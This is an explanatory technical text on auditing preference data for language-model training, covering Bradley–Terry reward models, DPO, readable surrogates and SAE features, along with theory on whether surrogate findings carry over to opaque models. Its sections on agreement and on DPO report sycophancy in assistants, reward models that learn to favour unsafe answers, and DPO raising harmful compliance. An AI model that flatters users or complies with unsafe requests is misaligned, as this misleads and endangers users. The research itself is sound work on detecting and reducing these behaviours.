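Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a score r, called its reward, and converts the gap between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs r. Its training minimises the average over all pairs of

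−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which pushes the rewards of chosen responses above those of rejected ones. Developers then train the language model to write responses that earn high rewards, with a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

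Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model. Rearranging the last formula gives the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

r = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the difference between their rewards. Writing p for the probability under the model in training and p₀ for the probability under the starting model, the loss for one pair becomes

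−log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Minimising this loss makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. With either method, any feature that regularly distinguishes chosen from rejected responses can affect the trained model, whether or not it was the reason for people's choices.

### A reward model that people can read

The Bradley–Terry formula works with any reward function, including a readable one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, write the reward as a weighted sum of a response's features. The probability then depends only on how the two responses differ:

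P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ₁ × difference in feature 1 + θ₂ × difference in feature 2 + …)

Logistic regression on feature differences, with a few named features and weights fitted to people's choices, is a data surrogate for preference data. It is the transparent counterpart of a neural reward model.

As an invented example, suppose that in every pair one response agrees with the user's opinion and the other challenges it, and that one of the two is 100 words longer. People pick the agreeing response 71% of the time when it is the longer one and 52% of the time when it is the shorter one. In log odds, these figures are 0.90 and 0.08. Length helps the agreeing response in the first case and hurts it in the second, so

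agreement + length = 0.90
agreement − length = 0.08

Agreement therefore adds 0.49 to a response's log-odds of winning, and an extra 100 words adds 0.41. Between responses of equal length, the agreeing one would win 62% of the time. If it were also the longer one in 80% of the pairs, a simple count would show it winning 67% of the time, because the count attributes some of the preference for length to agreement.

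Optimisation can magnify even a modest preference, such as a 62% win rate. If β is 0.1, the best possible trade-off multiplies the odds of an agreeing response over an equally long challenging one by e^(0.49/0.1), or about 130. Real training usually stops well short of that point, but an auditor still should not dismiss a weight because its effect on a single choice is small.

### Agreement with the user

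Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used this kind of regression in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* to look for the source of sycophancy, the tendency to seek users' approval at the expense of accuracy. They had found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. For example, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The developers of all five had used human feedback, so the team examined HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices between responses.

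In one audit, researchers sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of a preference dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. Each feature was +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response showed it more. The researchers then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which starts from a prior assumption about the weights and returns a range of plausible values for each. Their prior assumed small effects centred on zero. This shrinks a weight most when the feature differs in only a few pairs, so the audit could easily understate a rare pattern.

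The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, while a 52-billion-parameter preference model (also called a reward model) had reached about 72% on the same dataset. No single feature changed a response's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. People also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

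The near-equal accuracy shows that 23 readable features carry about as much predictive information as the large model had extracted. It doesn't show that the large model relied on the same features, since equally accurate models can rely on different ones, as the additive models fitted to COMPAS did. Sharma and colleagues therefore also examined the opaque preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They optimised responses against it by reinforcement learning and, separately, by generating many responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. As they optimised harder, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

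For comparison, they made a less sycophantic version of the preference model by showing it a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. When they used the ordinary version to pick the best of many responses, the answers were less truthful than when they used the less sycophantic one. The opaque model therefore favoured some sycophantic responses over truthful ones. But human judgements were only part of its training data, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that preference came from the pattern in HH-RLHF.

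Agreeing with a user is also often correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases by whether the user's claim was valid. They had a language model grade responses from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (a website whose users vote between two models' answers) and Community Alignment (a dataset with annotators in five countries). The table shows the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

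| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This conclusion fits Chatbot Arena less well than the other two datasets, because its voters favoured agreement more for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The figures are also simple differences, not adjusted for length or other features.

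To account for this, an auditor can add the validity of the user's claim as an input, along with a pairwise term for validity and agreement. Otherwise, a single weight for agreement averages over cases where agreeing is right and cases where it is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset that favours agreement only with valid claims carries some risk, because a model may learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

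### Finding features that nobody listed

GPT-4's 23 features cover only what the researchers thought to ask about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let an algorithm propose the features instead. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a list of mostly inactive features, many of which people can name. Their method has four steps:

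1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers with which an opaque model represents a text, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train an SAE to rewrite these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe how the responses differ. Keep the feature only if a second language model, applying that description to 300 new pairs, gives answers that correlate with the feature's activity.
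4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the features, with the difference in length as an extra input.

The first three steps don't use people's choices, so an auditor can run them before anyone pays for labels. They show which preferences a dataset could reveal, since people can't express a preference for a quality if the responses never differ in it. In PRISM, which collected responses from 21 language models, the responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, which instructed one model to write four responses with diverse values, the responses differed more in content.

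Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. The readable features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a neural reward model built on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Counting only improvement over guessing, the features captured on average 67% of the reward model's signal and 84% of the signal in the embeddings. The method therefore leaves about a third of the reward model's signal unreadable to the auditor.

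The strongest preference in Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that these were appropriate refusals of toxic requests, while the other response often contained unsafe content. HH-RLHF showed the opposite preference, with engagement with violent or illegal requests lowering the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as is common, may be training on contradictory signals.

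Reading the pairs also prevented a misinterpretation. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centre or left. The examples suggested that people rejected sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to their prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject even where it is relevant because, as Movva and colleagues note, a feature doesn't have to cause people's choices for a model to learn it.

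The researchers tested the finding about refusals on an opaque model, a reward model trained on the Chatbot Arena data. It got only 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, where guessing scores 25%. The reward model had therefore learned to favour unsafe responses, just as some of the classifiers trained on TruthfulQA had learned to favour negation. The researchers then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the reward model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant change in its other scores.

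This is direct evidence of transfer to a reward model. Reversing a label removes a bad example, but it also adds an example of the opposite preference, and that addition probably accounts for part of the improvement. The team didn't use the reward model to train a chat model.

Reward models don't pick up every simple signal, however. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) used HH-RLHF to train reward models from ten language models, and none reached an AUC of 0.74 from the text alone. With four extra inputs (length, a refusal indicator, a toxicity score and the similarity of response to prompt), the best reached 0.84. The toxicity score may have added outside information, but length and refusals are present in the text, so the text-only models probably left some of its information unused.

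### Written principles

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues presented in 2025, describes preferences in sentences from the start. A language model reads preference pairs and writes principles that would explain people's choices. A written principle is easier to check than an SAE feature, because anyone can read a pair and judge whether the principle fits. But Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, which missed the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena.

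Wojtowicz and colleagues also had a language model name the dimensions along which options differ. Their 15 dimensions for language-model responses captured about 6% of the variation in the embeddings, compared with 14% to 17% for dimensions of moral dilemmas, films and wines. This suggests that a short list of named qualities describes only a small part of how two responses differ. But the 6% doesn't measure how much of people's preferences the list covers, because much of the variation may be irrelevant to their choices.

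### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, predicted from preference data how training would change a language model, then trained the model to test their predictions. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. They first trained the model on Dolci's example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then applied DPO with about 260,000 preference pairs.

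Their SAE features, about 65,000 of them, came from the internal activity of the SFT model itself. (The main text and the appendix disagree about which layer and which training texts they used, which matters to anyone repeating the audit.) Single features were often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the team worked with groups:

1. Measure how much knowing whether one feature is active helps predict whether another is. Link the top 1% of feature pairs on this measure and find densely connected groups. This gave 814 groups.
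2. Sort the preference pairs into 512 clusters by the features active in either response, without regard to which response won.
3. For each preference pair and feature group, count the features active on more than 1% of the chosen response's tokens (words or parts of words) but not of the rejected one's. Subtract the count for the reverse case and divide by the size of the group. The result, u, runs from −1 to 1.
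4. Compare the average u inside each cluster of pairs with the average in the rest of the data.

The second step avoids a circular argument. If the researchers had grouped pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected responses, they would have been certain to find such a difference within a cluster.

For the comparison in the last step they use Welch's statistic, which divides the difference by its standard error:

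z = (ū_in − ū_out) / √(s²_in / n_in + s²_out / n_out)

Here ū is the average of u, s² is its variance and n is the number of pairs, each calculated separately inside and outside the cluster. The median cluster had 401 pairs. If u averaged 0.10 in a cluster of that size and 0.02 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both, z would be about 8.

Comparing a cluster with the rest of the data removes differences common to the whole dataset. For example, chosen responses may be longer in general, which gives every feature more chance to appear in them. But the comparison also hides any real preference that is equally strong everywhere, so an auditor should look at the overall averages as well.

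There are about 417,000 combinations of clusters and feature groups, so many will look unusual by chance. Bhalla and colleagues require an effect to have the same sign in both halves of the data, but this is a weak filter because a chance effect passes it half the time. They also rank findings by the smaller of the two half-sample effects, which gives better protection. The method tests each feature group separately, so a harmless feature that often accompanies a preferred one can appear to be preferred itself. Logistic regression would instead divide credit between the related features.

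A second version of the method starts by finding the prompts that most strongly express some concept. It then compares how chosen and rejected responses differ on those prompts with how they differ on the rest. This can distinguish a dataset that favours refusing dangerous requests from one that favours refusing harmless requests for advice.

The team measured how much each feature group changed by comparing responses the models generated before and after DPO. Predictions from the version that starts from response features accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), and those from the prompt-specific version accounted for 58% (R² = 0.58).

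The audit also found pairs in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. As predicted, the model became less safe, and its rate of harmful responses on a set of safety benchmarks rose from 15.7% before DPO to 21.7% after it. The share of harmless requests that it answered also rose, from 88.8% to 98.8%, so refusing less often was partly an improvement.

### How far the predictions were tested

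The R² of 0.9 is the most encouraging result so far for inferring what an opaque model will learn, but it was measured under favourable conditions. The test prompts came from Dolci, the training dataset, so the result doesn't show that the model would change in the same way on new kinds of request. The same SAE produced both the predictions and the measurements, and any change it couldn't represent would be missing from both. Because R² summarises all the feature groups together, it can also be high even if some individual predictions fail, especially for groups that change little.

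The effects of rare patterns are harder to predict. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower R² of 0.58 partly to the small size of the prompt clusters, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data. In Dolci, 0.1% is about 260 pairs, which is enough for a clear result in Welch's test but may be too few to change the model much.

The team also chose four narrow behaviours from the prompt-specific findings and tested each with 100 prompts written or selected for it. All four increased after DPO.

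| Behaviour | Before DPO | After DPO | Best result with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a benchmark from an anonymous description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Crude fan-fiction clichés (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |
| Web links that did not work, in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (score from 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |

These results are good evidence that uncommon patterns can transfer, and their measurement doesn't depend on the SAE. They don't establish a success rate, because the researchers picked the four for being striking. An auditor would also want to know how a random sample of the flagged patterns fared. The physics result was also narrow. On a broader set of sycophancy tests, the model's score was high before DPO and changed only slightly afterwards.

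### Whether SAE features are readable

The last step of Movva and colleagues' method is transparent because it is a logistic regression with at most 32 features plus length, but the inputs to that regression are not transparent. An opaque model produces the embeddings, the SAE turns them into features, and a language model guesses each feature's meaning from five examples.

The test in step 3 gives limited protection against a bad description of a feature. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it accounts for only 3% of the variation in the feature's activity. Two other checks were more reassuring. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote explanations of their choices, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for a random set of inactive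 features. Three outside researchers also reviewed 47 predictive features and judged all of them interpretable.

GPT-4's labels in the study by Sharma and colleagues also came from an opaque model, but their meaning was fixed in advance. Anyone can read two responses and check whether GPT-4 was right that one of them matched the user's opinion. An SAE feature is described only after its values have been learned, and the description may not fit them. The auditor can treat the description as a hypothesis and test it. For the refusal feature, this would mean labelling a few hundred pairs by hand for refusals and refitting the regression with those labels. If the effect remains, it no longer depends on the SAE.

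Bhalla and colleagues took their features from the model about to be trained, which helps in predicting transfer. Each feature reflects something the model already represents, so it should be easier for the model to learn than an arbitrary pattern of words. But the features are incomplete. The SAE reproduced 83% of the variance in the model's activity on Dolci's preference data, and the audit missed the rest.

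### Changing what the model learns

Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways of preventing a model from learning an unwanted behaviour during DPO:

- *Data filtering* removes the pairs, or the individual words, that show the behaviour.
- *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the behaviour. The model can then attribute the behaviour to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
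- *Activation steering* pushes the model's internal activity towards the behaviour during training, so that the weights don't need to change to produce it. Developers switch the push off afterwards.
- *Reward shaping* adds a term to the DPO loss that accounts for the behaviour.

With s as a score for how strongly a response shows the behaviour, reward shaping changes the loss to

−log σ(β × [the difference in log ratios] + λ × (s(chosen) − s(rejected)))

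At the start of training, the difference in log ratios is zero, and the gradient towards the chosen response is scaled by 1 − σ(0), or 0.5. If the behaviour contributes +2, this factor falls to 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, because the added term already explains most of the choice. This resembles residual training, in which an opaque model learns only what a readable one leaves unexplained. A negative λ strengthens the behaviour instead.

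The researchers first tried the interventions on traits they had planted: formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence, conflict avoidance and constant mentions of goblins. They rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses to show a trait and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs with new ones in which the chosen response showed it. The model acquired each trait, and the interventions generally reduced it, though filtering individual words worked less well for traits that spread over a whole response.

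The team knew which traits it had planted, so this experiment tested the repairs and not the audit. A fairer test of the audit would be to give the altered data to someone who didn't know what to look for. Even that test would provide little evidence about traits that pass from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data.

They repeated the work on weakened refusals with three more models. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of responses on the safety benchmarks that were harmful, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

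| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 / 88.8 | 21.7 / 98.8 | 15.6 / 96.0 | 4.0 / 84.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 / 89.6 | 13.2 / 98.0 | 5.8 / 93.2 | 1.4 / 80.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 / 90.0 | 14.3 / 100 | 5.1 / 97.6 | 3.4 / 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 / 88.4 | 19.7 / 97.6 | 5.0 / 94.0 | 0.3 / 85.6 |

The filter removed the pairs in which the rejected response was most clearly a refusal and the chosen one was not. This cancelled the rise in harmful responses in all four models, which supports the audit's conclusion that such pairs caused it. Removing a random 5% of pairs would be a useful control. Reward shaping reduced harmful responses further, but it also made three of the models refuse harmless requests more often than before DPO. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the table reports each method's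 best setting, chosen using these same benchmarks.

Activation steering was less consistent, and inoculation prompting did not reliably improve refusals. In a separate experiment on formatting, intervening against one habit, such as bold text or emoji, often reduced the others too.

The four narrow behaviours were much harder to remove. Filtering out the fan-fiction prompts, about 0.3% of the preference data, left the score at 3.91, no better than the 3.87 of ordinary DPO. Dropping all 9,732 pairs whose chosen response contained a web link reduced dead links only from 412 to 354, and this was the only statistically reliable improvement among the four. The team later found a much larger cluster of similar fan fiction in the SFT data. DPO on other pairs may have amplified what the model had already learned from that cluster. If so, the flagged pairs predicted the behaviour but were not its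 main cause. An auditor who finds a pattern in preference data should therefore search the data from earlier training stages before deciding what to remove.

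## When a finding carries over to the opaque model

Two accurate models must make similar predictions on average, but they can differ a great deal on small groups and can reach the same predictions from different inputs. The pneumonia team's assumption that a more accurate model would have learned whatever a less accurate one had is therefore not guaranteed to hold. Whether a network learns a particular artifact also depends on how easily it can extract the artifact from its inputs and on what else in the data predicts the label.

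### What accuracy guarantees

Take a yes-or-no outcome y, such as death from pneumonia. Let f(x) and g(x) be the probabilities that the surrogate and the opaque model predict for a patient with inputs x. The best possible prediction is the true probability for such patients, η(x). The mean squared error of f then has two parts:

E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(η(x) − y)²] + E[(f(x) − η(x))²]

There is no cross term because y − η(x) averages zero at every x. No model can avoid the first part. The second part is the excess error, e_f, and its square root is the root-mean-square distance between f and η. The same holds for g. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so the gap between f and g cannot exceed the distance from f to η plus the distance from η to g:

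√E[(f − g)²] ≤ √e_f + √e_g

Now take a group that makes up a share p of the data. Its squared gaps contribute p times their average to the overall mean, and nobody else's contribution can be negative. The mean squared gap within the group is therefore at most the overall figure divided by p. Since an average gap is never larger than the root-mean-square gap,

|average of f in the group − average of g in the group| ≤ (√e_f + √e_g) / √p

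Suppose both excess errors are 0.0004. That is very accurate for an outcome with a base rate of 0.11, where predicting 0.11 for everyone gives a squared error of about 0.098. Each square root is 0.02, so the limits are:

| Group | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| Everyone (root-mean-square gap) | 0.04 |
| 64% of patients (gap between averages) | 0.05 |
| 4% of patients (gap between averages) | 0.20 |

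If the surrogate's average prediction for each group is 0.11, the opaque model's average must lie between 0.06 and 0.16 for the larger group but could be anywhere from 0 to 0.31 for the smaller one, which is almost no constraint. Two models can actually differ by the full 0.2 that the limit allows in the smaller group. If the true risk there is 10%, one model could predict 20% for everyone in the group and the other 0%. With perfect predictions elsewhere, each would have an excess error of exactly 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.0004.

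The asthma pattern was even smaller, a fall in risk from about 11% to 9% for an average patient. If 4% of patients had asthma, a network that did not learn this pattern would be wrong by about 0.02 for those patients. This would add only 0.04 × 0.02² = 0.000016 to its mean squared error, too little for an ordinary comparison of test scores to reveal.

The bound also applies to models trained on log loss, the usual choice for classifiers, because the excess squared error is at most half the excess log loss (measured in natural logarithms). But the bound requires the same η for both models. If the surrogate has inputs that the opaque model lacks, such as the hospital's name, η must use those inputs too. The opaque model's excess error then includes the error caused by missing those inputs, which loosens the bound.

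In practice nobody knows η. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, work with an identity that avoids it:

E[(f − g)²] = 2 × (error of f + error of g − 2 × error of their average)

When two models have the same mean squared error, the mean squared gap between their predictions is four times the reduction in error from averaging them. For example, if each model has a squared error of 0.0900 and the average of their predictions has 0.0896, the mean squared gap is 0.0016 and the root-mean-square gap is 0.04.

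Eaton and colleagues use the identity to bound how much two independently trained models of the same kind can disagree. For networks, the bound depends on how much the lowest achievable error would fall if the network doubled in size. If it would hardly fall, two networks close to the lowest error for their size must nearly agree, even when both predict poorly. Similar results hold for boosting and regression trees. None of these results covers the gap between a transparent model and an opaque one, but they give some reason to expect that a finding about one well-trained network will hold for a retrained copy.

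Yes-or-no predictions leave more room for disagreement. According to *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017), two classifiers with error rates a and b can disagree on between |a − b| and a + b of cases. A surrogate with 15% errors and a network with 10% could therefore disagree on anywhere from 5% to 25% of cases. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that, under a calibration condition, two independently trained networks of the same design disagree on average as often as a single such network errs. Some disagreement between surrogate and network is therefore normal and doesn't show that they learned different patterns.

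### Agreement on a group's average

Calibration gives a tighter guarantee for small groups. A model is calibrated on a group if its average prediction for the group equals the share of the group that has the outcome. If 9% of asthmatics in the records died and both models are calibrated on asthmatics, both predict an average of 9% for them, regardless of the group's size or how the models differ otherwise. If each average is within one percentage point of the true rate, the two averages are within two percentage points of each other.

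In an unpenalised logistic regression with a yes-or-no input for asthma, the average predicted risk for asthmatics in the training data always equals their recorded death rate, because otherwise changing the asthma weight would improve the fit. This isn't guaranteed for a network, so the auditor has to compare its average prediction for asthmatics with their recorded death rate. The comparison is less precise when the group is small. For 200 patients with a 9% death rate, the standard error of that rate is about 2 percentage points, as large as the asthma effect itself. Reducing it to 0.2 points takes about 20,000 patients.

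Agreement on the average risk for asthmatics doesn't prove that the network learned the asthma term. If asthmatics in the data are younger than other patients, a network could predict a low average risk for them from age alone. Comparing asthmatics over 70 with other patients over 70 would help separate the two explanations, though these groups have fewer patients.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes a procedure that uses disagreements between two models to improve them. If the models differ substantially on enough cases, the recorded outcomes provide evidence that at least one is wrong, and the procedure corrects it. Afterwards the models nearly agree on almost all cases, so their average predictions are close on any sufficiently large group. Without this procedure, two models may disagree even if both have good test scores.

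### Same predictions, different inputs

Suppose that every patient with asthma in a dataset has an inhaler prescription and nobody else does. One model could give asthma a weight of 1 and the prescription a weight of 0, while another reverses these weights. Their predictions are identical for every record, so no test of accuracy or calibration on such data can distinguish them. They differ only for a new patient who has asthma or a prescription but not both. Setting the asthma weight to zero would repair the first model but leave the second unchanged.

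Two nearly identical inputs cause almost the same problem. If they differ in 1% of records and the effect changes the predicted probability by 0.1, the mean squared gap between the models' predictions is only 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001.

How the credit is divided depends on the training method. A penalty on squared weights would give each of the two identical inputs half. Ordinary boosted trees tend to favour the stronger of two correlated inputs, as the sparse EBM that Chang and colleagues fitted to COMPAS seems to have done. An opaque boosted-tree model trained on that data might also make little use of the race column, yet still make predictions that differ by race because of other inputs. The auditor should therefore predict transfer for a set of related inputs rather than for a single column.

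### Unfamiliar cases and the accuracy gap

Every guarantee so far concerns averages over data like the training data. If some kinds of case are up to w times as common in use as in training, the limit on the root-mean-square gap is multiplied by √w. With w = 25, the 0.04 in the example becomes 0.20. These guarantees put no limit on the gap for cases that never occur in training. The pneumonia records, for example, contain no patients with a normal recorded heart rate and none treated at home.

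If the surrogate and the network differ in accuracy, they must also disagree on some predictions. The root-mean-square gap between their predictions is at least the difference between √e_f and √e_g, and at most their sum. If the surrogate's excess error is 0.0025 and the network's is 0.0004, the gap lies between 0.03 and 0.07, but the scores don't show which predictions account for it. The network may have learned when to override the artifact, as RoBERTa mostly did on SNLI. It may also have learned further artifacts that the surrogate could not represent.

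### Simple patterns come first

For small groups and correlated inputs, the auditor has to rely on experiments on what networks tend to learn. Most of the older experiments suggest that simple patterns carry over from the surrogate to the opaque model.

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tracked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could explain during training. Their measure is

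I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

I(F; Y) is the information that the network's predictions F carry about the labels Y. I(F; Y | L) is the information they still add for someone who knows the linear classifier's predictions L. If I(F; Y | L) is zero, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

On handwritten digits, small photographs and synthetic data, the linear classifier explained most of the networks' early progress. In one task, networks separated five classes of photograph from five others. When a network became as accurate as the linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of the network's information about the labels. A random classifier equally informative about the labels would have explained 31%. The 80% is somewhat inflated, because for this task the researchers searched for the linear classifier that best matched the network.

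The linear classifier's contribution then levelled off and stayed there, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. This measure shows that the network kept getting right what the linear classifier got right. It doesn't show whether the network also kept making the linear classifier's mistakes, which are how an artifact does its damage.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) directly tested which features networks rely on. They counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using it needed fewer straight pieces to reach the best possible accuracy. One dataset had a single feature that needed one piece and many features that needed four, and each feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training, the researchers shuffled features across test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced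 the networks to guessing, while shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features and one simple feature.

They repeated the test with images that had a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks classified the images by the digit alone, although one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy on the photographs. In one test, the simple feature was 95% accurate and the complex features were perfect, but the networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%.

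These results make transfer more plausible for patterns that a logistic regression or short rule list can show. However, they come from datasets designed to contain one very easy feature, and whether a feature is simple depends on the form of the input. A surrogate can read the hospital's name from a single column, but a network that receives only the X-ray has to infer it from marks in the image.

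### Predictive and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that are often combined under "simplicity": a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. The researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more accurate. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal in the input, then compared each trained model's reliance on it with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

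Linear models stayed close to the optimum, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation was enough to create excess reliance on the shortcut. Deeper networks relied on it more. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive.

They also derived a rule for wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear activation, using several approximations. Such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

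a₁ × μ₁ > a₂ × μ₂

Here a is a feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the feature puts the two classes. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. In theory, the weaker feature becomes more influential once its signal is about 1.24 times as strong as the other's. Amplification made no difference in linear networks.

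This is a problem for an auditor who ranks artifacts by the size of their weights in a logistic regression. Those weights reflect how predictive each artifact is given the other inputs, but not how available it is to a network. The surrogate can therefore rank a prominent artifact below a faint one that the network barely uses.

Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network to recognise land and water birds in photographs where the background often matches the bird. As the background became more predictive in training, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Removing the background's colour or reducing its area raised accuracy on these images. These edits would not have affected a surrogate with one column for the bird and one for the background, because the columns would have stayed the same.

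Availability is hard to measure. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates it from 500 training images. The estimate rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label, so it did not separate availability from predictivity. It also failed to detect a shortcut that the network learned after another one. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that an artifact won't transfer.

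### What a pretrained model can already extract

Before fine-tuning, a language model has already learned features from a large amount of text. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* whether the ease of extracting those features predicts which ones the model will use. They measured this ease by training a classifier to detect a feature from progressively more examples and adding up its prediction losses in bits. The total, called the feature's description length, is smaller when the classifier learns to detect the feature quickly.

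They built 20 small datasets for judging whether sentences are grammatical. Each had a target feature that determined the label, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject, and a spurious feature that usually accompanied it, such as the sentence's length or a particular opening word. They then replaced between 0% and 50% of the training examples with sentences that had the spurious feature but the wrong grammar, and recorded how many of these counterexamples a model needed to perform almost perfectly.

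The easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, all early language models. When the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, the models used it even if the two always occurred together in training.

That last result shows how a finding could fail to carry over. A surrogate given only sentence length and opening words would have found a perfect predictor of the label, but the language model would not have depended on it. Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not show that extractability was the cause. They suggest testing this by changing how extractable a feature is before the final training.

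Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same tendency when a reward model guided the training instead of labels. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt contained a target feature, and for continuing it negatively if it didn't. For one easy target, 1% counterexamples was enough for the model to stop relying on the spurious feature, while a target that required counting spaces needed 50%. The researchers tested one pair of features at a time and discarded runs in which training failed, so real preference training could be less predictable.

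Both studies give the auditor a reason to count the examples that contradict an artifact. If the surrogate shows that negation predicts a true answer, for example, the number of false answers with a negation indicates how much evidence against the artifact the model will receive. Whether that evidence is enough depends on how easily the model can recognise what makes an answer true.

### Dataset size and architecture

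Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, combine complexity and evidence in one formula. They treat a network as if it were choosing the rule that describes the training labels in the fewest bits:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × average bits to correct its predictions

A complex, more accurate rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one but saves bits on each training example. It gives the shorter total description when N, the number of training examples, exceeds the extra bits needed to describe it divided by the bits it saves per example. If it takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples.

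The researchers tested this by training networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, using images with colours and hidden watermarks that also correlated with the label. They estimated the switching points from the formula, then trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.976 across configurations. The networks moved gradually from one feature to another, whereas the formula implies a sudden switch.

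More data was not always safer. With few examples, networks used colour. With more, they used the digit's shape, the intended feature. With more still, they learned the watermarks, which were complicated but even more predictive. An auditor who finds a simple artifact should ask whether the dataset is large enough for a network to learn a more predictive rule instead. A very large dataset can also teach artifacts too complicated for a surrogate to show.

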